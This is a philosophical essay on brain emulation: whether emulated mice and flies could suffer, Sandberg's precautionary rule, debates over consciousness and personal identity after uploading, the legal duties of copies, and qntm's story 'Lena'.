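Emulation would replace only some animal experiments. A brain emulation can't show whether a drug damages the liver. Fifty copies of one mouse are a poor substitute for fifty mice because they share the same quirks. Researchers would therefore still have to scan several animals. Developing the method would also use up live animals.

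If emulations can suffer, the ease of copying them could increase total suffering. Suppose a painful experiment now uses 20 live mice, and there is a 10% chance that emulated mice feel pain. Replacing the live mice with 20 emulated ones cuts the expected number of suffering animals from 20 to 2. But if the laboratory then runs the experiment 50 times because it is so easy, with 20 emulated mice each time, the expected number rises to 100. With that many runs, switching to emulations reduces expected suffering only if the chance that emulated mice feel pain is below 2%.

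### Sandberg's rule

Sandberg doesn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, and he sees no easy way to prove it. He therefore recommends assuming that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and treating it accordingly. If the regulations forbid pinching a live rat's tail, researchers shouldn't pinch an emulated rat's tail either.

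The rule allows for evidence to the contrary, and Sandberg gave examples in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. The simplest was internal electrical activity that looks nothing like the real animal's. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation was not conscious, he said, but a model that produced it would be getting close enough to a real brain to be worrying.

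Even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates, as Ars Technica points out, so the rule would give little practical protection to an emulated worm and would start to matter with mammals.

Sandberg's main practical measure is to block pain. Real painkillers have side effects and wear off, whereas a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain, or the whole pain system. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* describes a talk in which he also raised the emulated animals' quality of life. This matters because a mouse that feels no pain may still suffer from fear, hunger or boredom, and a simulated cage is likely to be even duller than a real one.

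Blocking pain also changes the animal. A mouse without a pain system is useless for testing painkillers, and it may behave oddly in other experiments, since pain affects how animals move, sleep and learn. The scientists who most need an accurate emulation would therefore have the strongest reason to leave the pain in. It is fair to compare their emulation with the live mouse they would otherwise use, which certainly can suffer. A rule that made emulated experiments as hard to approve as live ones would remove one of the main reasons to switch.

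When Sandberg circulated a draft of the paper, a reader in the LessWrong discussion *Ethics of brain emulation* objected that he never defined suffering. Another reader replied that science can study pain without a rigorous definition of it. Researchers could find out what happens in people's brains when they report suffering, then look for the same process elsewhere. That would be a useful way to check whether an emulated person is suffering. For a mouse, researchers would have to assume that its suffering works like ours, and for any emulation, that the process still causes suffering when a computer carries it out.

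### Faulty and unfinished emulations

The first emulations will probably be flawed. According to Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has warned that the first conscious machines would be defective and would suffer because of it. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reports that he wants a ban on research that aims to create artificial consciousness.

A defect in an emulation could cause pain. In a living animal, inhibitory neurons hold back pain signals, and damage to them can cause lasting pain even when the rest of the body is uninjured. If the tracing software missed enough inhibitory synapses, an emulated mouse might be in pain from the moment the program started. Without a working body it couldn't squeal or limp, so its builders would have to look for signs of pain in its simulated neural activity. They might also run thousands of faulty versions before they got one that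 worked.

Sandberg's rule that researchers should treat an emulation like the corresponding animal fits these cases badly, because a damaged emulation may be much worse off than a healthy mouse. Abnormal activity does not rule out suffering, since a brain in constant pain would also produce it. A safer procedure would be to run each new version for a fraction of a second, compare activity in its pain pathways with recordings from a resting mouse, and stop if they differ.

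Stopping a suffering emulation is reasonable for a mouse, since laboratories already kill animals that are suffering, but not for a person. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans could produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of", and that researchers might not be allowed to switch them off. He was unsure whether they could store such a person and try to build a better version. Storing someone causes no suffering, but if nobody ever restarts the file, it is much the same as death for that person.

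### Why a faithful copy might be conscious

Everything so far depends on whether an emulation could feel anything. Most of those who think it could are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by injury and makes an animal pull away, protect the wound and avoid the same danger later. If functionalists are right, an emulation that reproduces those causes and effects has pain, whatever it is made of.

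The philosopher David Chalmers defended a similar conclusion in 1995 with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Then they replace another, and so on until the whole brain is silicon. Since each chip does its neuron's job, you behave the same throughout. If the silicon brain has no experience, then yours must have disappeared along the way, and there are two ways this could have happened:

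1. It vanished all at once, so that a single neuron made the difference between normal experience and none. This seems arbitrary.
2. It faded gradually. Halfway through, you would be looking at a tomato and seeing a faint, washed-out pink, while sincerely insisting that it was bright red. You would be thinking clearly, yet be badly wrong about your own experience.

Chalmers finds both so implausible that he concludes the silicon brain would be conscious.

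Critics can accept the second possibility. Some people who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see, so sincere people do make huge mistakes about their experience. Chalmers answers that those patients have damaged reasoning, whereas the person with the chips does not. That is true, but the thought experiment guarantees that the person will say the same things whether or not the experience remains, so those statements can't be evidence that it does.

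The argument also assumes that each chip reproduces everything about a neuron that affects the rest of the brain, including its response to neuromodulators, which nobody can yet achieve. Even then, it covers only a brain of 86 billion chips, each physically connected to its neighbours, which is a different object from a data centre running a program that simulates neurons. Chalmers thinks the program would preserve the same pattern of cause and effect inside the machine, but his opponents dispute this.

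Holden Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that a faithful copy of a person would insist that it was conscious, even though nobody had programmed it to say so. Its statement would come from the same chain of causes that leads us to say we are conscious. Anyone who dismisses the copy's statement has to explain why that chain is evidence of consciousness in a human but not in a copy.

A copy's claim to be conscious is good evidence only if its speech comes from the scan. An AI model trained on human writing may say that it is conscious because people have written such sentences, and an emulation that engineers had adjusted until it talked convincingly would raise the same problem. A sceptic can also reply that each of us knows about our own consciousness directly, without inferring it from what we say. The argument also doesn't help with a mouse, which can't say whether it is conscious.

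Sandberg hopes to settle whether emulations can suffer by building a human emulation and asking it whether it is conscious and in pain. But both sides already expect a faithful copy to say yes, so that answer wouldn't settle the question. If the copy said no, researchers would first check the scan for errors.

### Why it might feel nothing

The philosopher John Searle considered something very like brain emulation in 1980. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the symbols. Critics suggested that a program would understand Chinese if it copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied by replacing the rule book with a huge system of water pipes, one for each connection in that brain. The man follows instructions to open and close valves until the right answer comes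 out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, because the system copies the pattern of the firing but not whatever it is about real neurons that produces understanding.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole system lacks understanding. The rainstorm comparison assumes what it is meant to prove, that pain is like wetness, which a simulated storm lacks, rather than like addition, which a simulated calculator really performs. An emulated mouse would feel pain if pain is more like addition, but not if it is like wetness. Searle's examples make the comparison with wetness vivid without giving much reason to believe it.

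Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a more specific reason. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A number called Φ (phi) measures this integration. Each part of an ordinary computer chip interacts directly with only a few others at a time, so the chip's Φ is very low whatever program it runs. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch therefore concluded in 2015 that an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a human brain would experience almost nothing. Chips whose physical connections resembled a brain's might be different, in which case a laboratory could harm an emulated mouse just by moving the same file to another type of machine.

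The theory has strange consequences. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple grid of logic gates that does nothing intelligent could have a larger Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In 2019 Doerig and colleagues also pointed out that for any network with feedback, engineers can in principle build one without feedback that gives the same outputs over a limited time and has a Φ of zero. No behavioural test could then show which of the two was conscious, so it is hard to see how experiments could confirm the theory.

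Others think that only living things can be conscious. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, argues that software can't be conscious because people can copy, reset and repeat it endlessly, whereas a living organism is a unique individual that keeps changing and can never return to an earlier state. Belrose, a former AI researcher, used to assume that a sufficiently advanced AI could be conscious, but found that every theory of AI consciousness led to absurd conclusions.

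Resetting an emulation raises puzzles, such as whether running the same painful second twice is twice as bad, but these don't show that the pain is unreal. If a doctor could return a patient's brain to exactly the state it was in before an operation, the operation would still have hurt while it was happening. Belrose's argument is also hard to apply to an emulation with full plasticity that runs for years without ever being reset.

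A better version of the biological argument is Mandelbaum's suggestion, reported by Chomanski, that consciousness may arise from the brain's constant conversion of information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, software that only calculates the results of that conversion might lack consciousness, even if it predicted every spike. Nobody has shown or ruled out that the conversion matters in this way.

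None of these arguments is strong enough to show that an emulated mouse almost certainly feels pain, or that the chance is negligible. Sandberg's rule is meant for this kind of uncertainty, and the earlier calculation shows why even a small chance of pain matters when copies are cheap.

### The flies in the games

In September 2026 hobbyists gave the rule something to apply to by posting hundreds of programs that used fruit fly wiring, many of them games. The writer Matt Webb felt uneasy about this. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) says he thinks the model is unlikely to be sentient, so he doesn't imagine a fly being tormented inside the software. But he sees sentience as a scale, on which ants rank only just above rocks, and he thinks the pattern of a fly's neurons captures something essential about the fly.

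On reflection, Webb decided that the lack of respect was what bothered him. One program connects the fly to Super Mario 64 but requires users to supply their own copy of the game, and he finds it ironic that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its connectome. He thinks the models deserve to be taken more seriously because they come from a living animal, and the next one might come from a cat or a baby. They might also lead to sentient software in the future, though he calls this highly speculative. He doesn't want the experiments to stop. He thinks it would be inconsistent to object, since scientists have bred and killed many millions of fruit flies and he eats meat himself. He would like people to start practising respect and gratitude in small ways.

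Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, asks readers to imagine that the copied wiring belonged to their cat, their nephew or themselves. The example shows that suffering isn't the only concern. A crude model of a nephew's wiring might feel nothing, but his family could still reasonably object to strangers making it play Doom.

Mineault denied that the virtual flies are conscious when responding to a cruder version of the worry, a Reddit user's suggestion that people were torturing the fly. His evidence is mostly about how much of a real fly the wiring map leaves out. This directly supports his claim that nobody has uploaded a fly, but it supports his claim that the virtual flies aren't conscious only if such a crude copy can't feel anything, which is likely but a separate claim.

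Sandberg's rule leads to a similar conclusion. Models like the 2024 one are inactive until stimulated, whereas a living fly's brain is active even without stimulation. Such a large difference from the real animal's activity is the kind of evidence Sandberg had in mind. The inactivity also doesn't look like a damaged brain in distress. Chalmers's and Karnofsky's arguments don't apply either, since both concern copies that work like the original.

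It matters less that most of these models have fixed weights. Some people with brain damage can't form new lasting memories but still feel pain, and a sudden pain hurts before any synapse has had time to change lastingly. Both facts count against Webb's view that experience and learning are basically the same thing, which would rule out experience in any model whose synapses never change. An accurate fixed-weight mouse might therefore be able to suffer from moment to moment. It couldn't learn to dread the next experiment, and even a hundred bad runs would have no lasting effect on it, so it would be spared some of the worst of what a live laboratory animal goes through.

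Even if the rule applied fully to the fly models, their makers would owe them only what people owe a fly, which at present is very little. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which many scientists and philosophers signed in 2024, states that there is a realistic possibility that insects have conscious experience. If laboratories begin to protect live flies for that reason, the rule would extend the same protection to accurate emulations of them.

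### Who would protect an emulated mouse

Whoever controls the computer could change, copy or delete an emulated animal at will. Chomanski compares making one to accepting an offer from a genie. In this scenario, all the stray kittens and puppies in a city are about to die, before their brains can register anything as good or bad. The genie can save them only by placing them with families who will have complete power over them. Accepting would be fine if people were reliably just, but terrible if they enjoyed cruelty. Chomanski concludes that whether it is right to make emulated animals depends largely on what stops people from abusing them.

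He doubts that existing institutions would do this well. There is little solid evidence that research review boards protect their subjects effectively. The main US animal welfare law excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, although other rules cover them in publicly funded research. An emulated mouse treated like a live one could therefore also lack that law's protection.

Chomanski suggests that emulated people could pay competing protection agencies out of their earnings, which an emulated mouse couldn't do. For animals, he proposes letting outsiders sue on an abused animal's behalf and keep part of the damages. This would give people a financial reason to look for cruelty, but it could also lead them to hope for it, which he thinks liability insurers might help to control. He doesn't solve the problem of how an outsider would prove to a court that software can suffer, which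 would be necessary to win unless the law had already adopted something like Sandberg's rule.

Recent guidance has gone further on living tissue. In November 2025 the Asilomar conference in California discussed human neural organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Its report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), finds that existing oversight falls short. It covers the welfare of animals that receive transplanted tissue and what donors should know about the use of their cells. Both questions would arise with emulations, which also begin with tissue from a particular individual. But anyone who thinks that only living things can feel has more reason to worry about organoids than about emulations, because organoids are alive.

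*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives a reason to write rules for emulations early. Useful emulations are not close, so nobody yet has an incentive to discount their interests. That will change once a laboratory has spent $1 billion on an emulated mouse and wants to recover the money. Companies may already have some incentive to do the opposite and claim that they have made a real animal, since such claims attract attention, as Eon Systems' announcement about its fly did. If a company sincerely made that claim about an emulated mouse, Sandberg's rule would require it to treat the emulation as a real mouse.

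## One scan, two people: whether the person who is copied survives

If a surgeon has her brain scanned by a process that destroys it, she might wake up as software, or she might die and leave behind someone else who remembers being her. Philosophers disagree about which would happen. The copy would be equally skilled either way, but the answer might affect whether the surgeon's debts, marriage and medical licence carry over to it.

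The disagreement is about numerical identity, which means being the same individual rather than being exactly alike. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed the twin, Chalmers would survive. In the same way, a perfect emulation of the surgeon could be somebody else. The cases below assume that the copying is perfect and the copy is conscious, so only identity is in doubt.

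Four views dominate the debate:

- According to psychological theories, a later person is the surgeon if that person's memories, beliefs and plans developed from hers in the right way. The wide version allows anything to carry them forward, including a computer file. The narrow version requires the same brain throughout.
- According to biological theories, the surgeon is a human animal and lasts exactly as long as that animal lives. The philosopher Eric Olson is a leading defender.
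- Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what matters in survival. What matters is continuity of memory and character, which one person can have with two later people at once.
- According to branching identity, which Michael Cerullo of the Brain Preservation Foundation defended in 2015, one person can continue as several people, each with an equal claim to be her.

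The table applies these views to four versions of the surgeon's story.

| | Psychological (wide version) | Biological | Parfit | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive scan, one copy | She survives as the copy | She dies | She keeps what matters | She survives as the copy |
| Harmless scan, and she stays alive | Disputed: she survives in her body, or not at all | She survives in her body, and the copy is someone new | She has what matters with both | She survives as both |
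| Destructive scan, two copies | Usually, neither copy is her | She dies | Neither copy is her, but this is about as good as surviving | She survives as both |
| Replacement neuron by neuron | She survives | She survives if the rest of her body does | She keeps what matters | She survives |

### A destructive scan with one copy

On the wide psychological theory, the surgeon survives a destructive scan as she would a general anaesthetic. She loses consciousness in a hospital and wakes up in a data centre, and she survives even if decades pass in between. On the narrow version she dies, because her brain is gone. Weber writes in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that the narrow version is arguably the closest thing philosophers have to a standard view.

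In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Olson distinguishes the claim that a computer could support a person from the claim that one of us could become that person. Supporters of uploading tend to treat the two as one. He compares the second claim to the religious doctrine of resurrection. Even if there is a next world full of people like us, believers still have to explain how someone whose body has rotted in a grave gets there.

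Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, two philosophers who doubt that anyone could survive uploading, raise a similar difficulty. To survive, the surgeon would have to jump from her brain to the computer without passing through the space between, a kind of motion they call "oddly discontinuous". Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reply that minds don't have locations and so don't have to travel, since a brain runs a mind much as a printed book carries a story.

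In another objection, Olson imagines two societies devoted to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, each with a scan of his brain from shortly before his death. The British society has a long list of questions for him but thinks he has suffered enough, so it wants to question a replica. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract tourists. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. If that procedure brings Wittgenstein back, nobody can make a mere replica of him, yet Olson thinks an original and a copy plainly differ.

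A defender of the psychological theory can accept that the British society can't have what it wants, which is odd but not contradictory. The plan wouldn't spare anyone in any case, because a faithful replica would find the questioning as distressing as Wittgenstein would. A hospital that wants to question a dead surgeon's emulation should worry about the same distress, whether or not the emulation is the surgeon.

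### A harmless scan

A scan that leaves the original person alive is only a thought experiment for now, but it is the case that makes uploading look most like death. In it, a surgeon gets up after the scan and drives home while her copy starts work in a data centre. If the technicians then told her that they could kill her painlessly because she was already safe in the computer, she would not be reassured.

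Chalmers turns this reaction into an argument:

1. After a harmless scan, the copy is not the original person.
2. If the copy is not the original person after a harmless scan, it is not the original person after a destructive scan.
3. Therefore, after a destructive scan, the copy is not the original person.

In *Mind uploading*, his reply to Chalmers, Pigliucci (2014) thinks this settles the matter. If the two procedures differ only in whether the original brain is destroyed, he writes, then with destructive uploading "we just committed suicide (or murder, as the case may be)". John Danaher, who reviewed the exchange for IEET, criticized the reply, pointing out that Chalmers had already made the same argument and that Pigliucci ignored gradual replacement, the form of uploading that Chalmers thinks people are most likely to survive.

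One way to resist the argument is to reject its second premise. On "closest continuer" theories, a person survives as whoever is most closely related to her afterwards. While the surgeon's body is alive, she is the person in that body. If the scan destroys her body, the copy is the closest continuer and therefore is her. The drawback is that her survival depends on something that doesn't affect the copy. Two copies could start up in exactly the same state, yet one would be the surgeon and the other wouldn't, only because of what had happened to a body in another building.

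Many psychological theorists instead add a rule against branching, under which a later person is the surgeon only if nobody else is continuous with her in the same way. Olson shows that this rule works badly when a scan does her no physical damage. Both the woman who drives home and the copy are psychologically continuous with the surgeon, so neither is her, and the scan has ended her existence. He adds that, for all we know, Martians could be secretly scanning him, and he might then cease to exist mid-sentence without anyone noticing.

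Olson objects to the natural fix, which is to say that she survives in her body because it is the same body. The wide theory lets her survive a destructive scan precisely because she doesn't need her body, so he argues that its defenders can't appeal to the body just to avoid an awkward result.

### Two copies and the logic of identity

If the technicians destroy her brain and start two copies, neither has the original body, so there is no obvious favourite. Write S for the surgeon before the scan and A and B for the copies. The duplication argument then runs as follows:

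1. If this kind of copying preserves identity, then A = S and B = S.
2. If A = S and B = S, then A = B, because identity is transitive: things identical to the same thing are identical to each other.
3. But A ≠ B. One can be asleep while the other is teaching.
4. So this kind of copying does not preserve identity when there are two copies.
5. When there is only one copy, the technicians do the same thing to the same brain.
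6. So this kind of copying does not preserve identity when there is only one copy either.

The logic is sound up to the fourth line. The rule against branching blocks the last step because it makes survival depend on the number of copies. Olson finds that arbitrary, because starting B has no effect on A. If the technicians start A on Monday and the surgeon survives as A, it is hard to believe that they end her life on Tuesday by starting B in another room.

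Parfit accepts that neither copy is the surgeon but denies that this is a disaster. His own example was a patient whose brain is divided and whose two halves are transplanted into different bodies. People have survived the removal of half the brain as a treatment for epilepsy, so the patient could presumably survive as either half alone. If both transplants work, she loses nothing she would have had if only one had worked, so it would be strange to call the result a death.

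Supporters of branching identity say that the surgeon survives as both copies. They mean something like the way a road continues along both branches of a fork, even though the branches are separate. They can't mean strict identity, because then copies A and B would be the same person. The weaker claim avoids that contradiction and comes close to Parfit's view. The main difference is that Cerullo thinks there is a real fact about whether the surgeon's stream of consciousness continues, and that it continues in both copies. No test could confirm this, since each copy would report an unbroken life either way.

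Wiley and Koene, who also favour branching, compare a person to a song that exists in many recordings. The comparison makes copying seem harmless, but it makes deletion seem harmless too, because destroying one recording doesn't hurt the song. Switching off one of two emulated surgeons, however, ends the life of someone who may have plans.

Even people who think they would survive as software disagree about whether it is acceptable to delete a copy. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes two views. One is that each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting it is a death. The other is that a person consists mainly of memories, so deleting a copy may be acceptable as long as the memories continue elsewhere. Most workers in Hanson's economy are copies that exist for a day or less, and on the first view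 each of them dies when its shift ends.

Parfit's view also weakens the motive for uploading. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who hope to live on as software must either adopt a theory like Parfit's and explain why they should want to survive, or keep the ordinary view of survival and explain how uploading could let them survive.

### Replacement neuron by neuron

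Chalmers is most optimistic about gradual replacement, which he also used to argue that a silicon brain would be conscious. In this version, surgeons replace 1% of a person's brain each month, so the whole brain is artificial after 100 months.

The transitivity of identity, which causes trouble when there are two copies, supports the view that a person survives gradual uploading. If the person after one month is the person who started, the person after two months is the person after one, and so on, then the person after 100 months is the person who started. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that one of the steps kills her. But each step can be as small as replacing a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time without dying.

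The surgeons could then work faster. If she survives a replacement that takes 100 months, it is hard to see why she wouldn't survive one that takes a day, a minute or a second. At the limit they replace everything at once, which looks much like a destructive scan. Chalmers presents this as an argument for optimism about scanning, but he isn't sure of it. He is fairly confident that a person survives gradual replacement, but he would hesitate to undergo a destructive scan.

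Wiley and Koene argue that this caution is inconsistent. They compare procedures that end with exactly the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and use instant replacement as a bridge between the other two:

1. Instant replacement and scanning differ only in distance. An artificial neuron can't occupy the same spot as the cell it replaces, so its job always jumps between 10 and 100 microns. A copy across the room is a few metres away. It would be odd if a person could survive a jump of microns but not one of metres.
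2. Instant and gradual replacement differ only in speed. Finishing in 100 days already means replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in a day means a million every second. Any speed limit for survival would be arbitrary.
3. So gradual replacement and scanning must have the same result. Either she survives both or she survives neither.

The distances in gradual replacement also add up. With 86 billion neurons, jumps of 10 microns total 860 kilometres, and jumps of 100 microns total 8,600 kilometres. If her identity instead faded as the distance or speed increased, two artificial brains that matched atom for atom might be 80% and 30% the same person as she was, with no measurable difference between them.

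Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces your car's parts one at a time over many years, you still have the same car, but if it scraps the car overnight and builds the same model from new parts, you have a new one. He argues that this is because an object has to cause its own later states. When a mechanic fits one new part, the old parts still cause most of what the car does next, and the new part gradually becomes one of the old parts.

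Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts. Each new part takes three units of time to become established. If the owner replaces one part per unit, three parts are new at any moment and 97 are established. At five parts per unit, 85 are established, and at ten, 70 are. If the owner replaces all 100 at once, none are established, and the old object has no direct role in producing the next state. A brain scan is like that last case, so Weber concludes that the surgeon could survive gradual replacement but not scanning.

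This shows that the cautious position is consistent, which is all Weber sets out to prove, but not that it is true. He has to assume that a person lasts only as long as the object that supports her mind, which anyone who accepts the wide psychological theory rejects. Chalmers also doubts that such examples tell us much about people, because a person's survival doesn't seem to be a matter of words in the way that a rebuilt ship's identity may be.

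According to the biological theory, the surgeon is an animal and can survive the replacement of an organ. Weber notes that the brain isn't essential on the standard version of the theory, so the surgeon could survive with an artificial brain in her living body. She would die if technicians later moved the brain's work to a data centre and discarded her body.

But gradual replacement would do little to widen access to her expertise, because it produces only one surgeon. To produce more, technicians would have to copy the finished artificial brain, which would raise the same problem as the harmless scan.

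### Whether to take the risk

*Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014) collects much of this debate, including the chapters by Chalmers, Pigliucci, and Corabi and Schneider. It also includes the philosopher Nicholas Agar's "On the Prudential Irrationality of Mind Uploading". Uploading is imprudent if it might be fatal and the person has a lot to lose, even without proof that it is fatal.

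Suppose the surgeon is 45, expects to live another 40 years and thinks she has a 40% chance of surviving a destructive scan. She would need 100 years as software to break even on expected years of life (100 × 0.4 = 40). If she expected 1,000 years, the calculation would favour the scan, but many people would still refuse a 60% chance of death at 45. If she had a month to live, she would risk only that month. The scan is therefore a poor bet for an expert at the peak of her career, the kind of person Hanson expects employers to want first, and a much better one for an expert who is dying.

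She can't get much more certainty than this from professional opinion. Surveys have asked philosophers about teleportation, in which a machine destroys the traveller's body and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter.

| Who answered | Procedure | Survival | Not survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 931 philosophers, 2009 | Teleportation | 38% | 31% |
| Philosophers, survey published in 2023 | Teleportation | 35.2% | 40.1% |
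| 22 brain-preservation practitioners, 2025 | Whole brain emulation | 73% | 23% |

Chalmers reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, philosophers' answers varied with their theories of identity. Those who favoured a psychological theory chose survival over death by 67% to 22%, and those who favoured a biological theory chose death by 70% to 12%. More philosophers favoured a psychological theory (34%) than a biological one (17%), but many had no settled view. In the later survey, 10.1% were undecided and 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter.

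The practitioners' figures come from McKenzie and colleagues, who invited 46 people working in brain preservation and heard from 22 between April and June 2025. Thirteen mostly or fully expected emulation to count as genuine revival, three leaned that way, one was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected it not to count. Many of these people have built careers on the hope of revival, so the five sceptics are perhaps more surprising than the 16 optimists. McKenzie and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which only about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

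The copies' own testimony couldn't settle whether the original person survives. One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation. Broderick notes that people who believe in uploading will buy it as soon as it works, and that their emulations will have little reason to regret it. Most emulated people would then be copies of believers, so their near-unanimous view that they had survived would reflect who had signed up rather than whether they were right.

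### What the patient needs

A patient who can't breathe needs someone who can open an airway, whether or not that person is the same one who trained as a surgeon 20 years ago. Skill is a quality, so an exact copy of the surgeon would have it under every theory of identity. Even if all the pessimists about uploading are right and the surgeon dies in the process, emulation could still give the public access to her expertise.

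Some of the surgeon's duties would also pass to the copies, whether or not they are the same person as her. If a patient told her a secret, every copy would know it and should keep it for the same reason she should. Other rights and duties belong to a particular person and are much harder to assign.

A medical licence certifies competence, which a copy shares, and a medical board could confirm this by examining the copy. It also ties a record of conduct to one individual, so that the board can suspend someone who harms patients. If a surgeon is copied and copy A operates while drunk, suspending copy B would be unfair, since B did nothing. If A's mistake comes from something the surgeon misunderstood in medical school, the board should stop both copies from operating until they have retrained. The board would therefore need to license each copy separately and record when they split.

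Liability for what the surgeon did before the scan is more awkward. Suppose she leaves a swab inside a patient on Monday, technicians scan her destructively on Tuesday, and the patient wins $600,000 in damages. On the biological theory, she is dead, so the patient can claim only against her estate. On the psychological theory, a single copy is the surgeon and owes the money. But if that theory includes the rule against branching, two copies would both be new people who owed nothing, so a surgeon could escape large debts by paying for a second copy.

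No court would accept that, and branching identity gives a more sensible result. Both copies continue the surgeon, so both are liable, and the patient can collect the $600,000 from either or from both together, but only once. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* applies such an account to legal and moral responsibility. Punishment is harder to share than a debt. If the surgeon had committed a crime that carries six years in prison, imprisoning both copies for the full term would mean 12 years of imprisonment for one crime, but releasing one would free someone who remembers committing it and has the same character that led to it.

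Property raises the opposite problem, because every copy wants a share. Chalmers finds it natural that, after a harmless scan, the person in the original body keeps their possessions and friends. But he admits that if the original person survives equally as both the person in that body and the copy, it is uncomfortable to explain why only one should have those rights. If a destructive scan produces two copies, neither has the original body. They could divide a $1 million estate equally, but if technicians later brought the total to 1,000 copies, each share would be $1,000.

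Hanson's contract lawyer avoids this by agreeing beforehand that the copy will support itself. A government could require a similar agreement from everyone and keep a register of which copy inherits the licence, the debts and the house. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, suggest that identity after uploading may be partly a social construction, and a register would make it one for legal purposes. Creditors would know which copy to pursue, but the surgeon still would not know whether she was going to die. The copy without the house would also still remember owning it.

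Promises and marriage are the hardest to settle by registration, because they involve someone who cares which person they are dealing with. If the surgeon promised a nervous patient that she would operate herself, he may be happy with a copy once he understands that it will operate just as well. Her husband might not want a replacement, even one with all her qualities, because he married a particular person. If he does accept the copies, two people remember the wedding and love him, and registering one as his wife doesn't help the other. On the biological theory, he is a widower and free to marry either of them.

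### Copies that grow apart

These problems are mildest just after the split. For the first hour, the two copies would give the same answer to almost any question, and treating them as one professional would do little harm. A year later, A might have learned a new technique, and B might have lost confidence after a patient's death. The exams that the original surgeon passed would then be weaker evidence of either copy's ability, and the board would have to test them separately. A colleague who asks what the surgeon thinks about a case may get two different answers, with no reason to count one as hers over the other.

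Running copies faster would shorten the period in which they are nearly interchangeable. Suppose copy A runs at human speed and copy B runs ten times faster. After five calendar years, A has lived for five years since the scan and B for 50. If the surgeon was 45 when she was scanned, B has lived longer as software than she had as a human, and it may have forgotten much of her career.

The philosopher Thomas Reid described a similar problem in 1785. An old general remembers being a young officer, and the officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If identity required direct memory, the general would be the same person as the officer, and the officer the same person as the boy, but the general and the boy would be different people. Psychological theorists usually answer that a chain of overlapping memories is enough for identity. By that standard,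 B is as closely tied to the surgeon as A is, however much B has forgotten.

A chain of psychological connections may be enough for a person to survive without being enough to blame them for what they did earlier. If the patient with the swab doesn't fall ill until five years after the scan, A would probably remember the operation and could explain what went wrong, but B might have to look it up, as a stranger would. It would be reasonable to make both contribute to the damages, since both began with the surgeon's assets, but much less reasonable to suspend B's licence for a careless habit that B had unlearned 40 years earlier by its own clock.

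## The brain scan in the short story "Lena": what consent to being copied would have to cover

Dividing a surgeon's duties among her copies assumes that she agreed to be copied, but agreeing to a scan does not settle most of what could happen afterwards. The writer qntm imagined how badly this could go in "Lena", a short story published online in 2021 and written as an encyclopedia entry about the first human brain image that a computer could run. The title refers to a 1972 *Playboy* photograph of the model Lena Forsén, which engineers used for decades as a standard test picture.

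### What happens to Miguel Acevedo

In the story, researchers at the University of New Mexico scan Miguel Acevedo, a young neurology graduate, in 2031. The scan does him no harm. When they first run the image, the emulated Acevedo feels extreme discomfort because of a fault in his simulated sense of touch. He asks them to stop, and they do after about seven minutes.

For 18 years, laboratories copy the image only with permission from Acevedo or from an organisation he founded to manage the rights. Then it emerges that people have been sharing and experimenting on it without asking. Acevedo tries to stop them, but American courts rule that he has no right to control how the image is used. Late in life he calls the upload his greatest mistake and wants every copy deleted. After his death, millions of copies are running at any moment.

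Companies use the copies to drive vehicles, control warehouse robots, analyse data and write reports. Acevedo agreed to the scan before anyone knew what such work would be like, so his copies wake up cheerful and curious, while most later uploads wake up in terror. Operators keep the copies cooperative by lying to them. They say the year is 2033, the date that worked best in experiments, and invent a reason for the original's absence. If they have to admit the true year, they say the original is enjoying his retirement. The copies' performance on menial work drops after 200 to 300 hours, and they revolt within another 100.

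In the Hacker News discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)*, one reader calls the story a parable about slavery and labour rights, and mentions that qntm later wrote a post titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading". The reader also points out that operators wouldn't need to secure an upload's cooperation every time they started it, because they could do it once and save the result. That would be worse for the person, since a single agreement obtained under pressure could be duplicated a million times.

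### Nine permissions

Acevedo agreed to the scan and, for a while, to each copy. No one asked him or the copies about the warehouse. The table lists separately the permissions that a surgeon's scan would involve.

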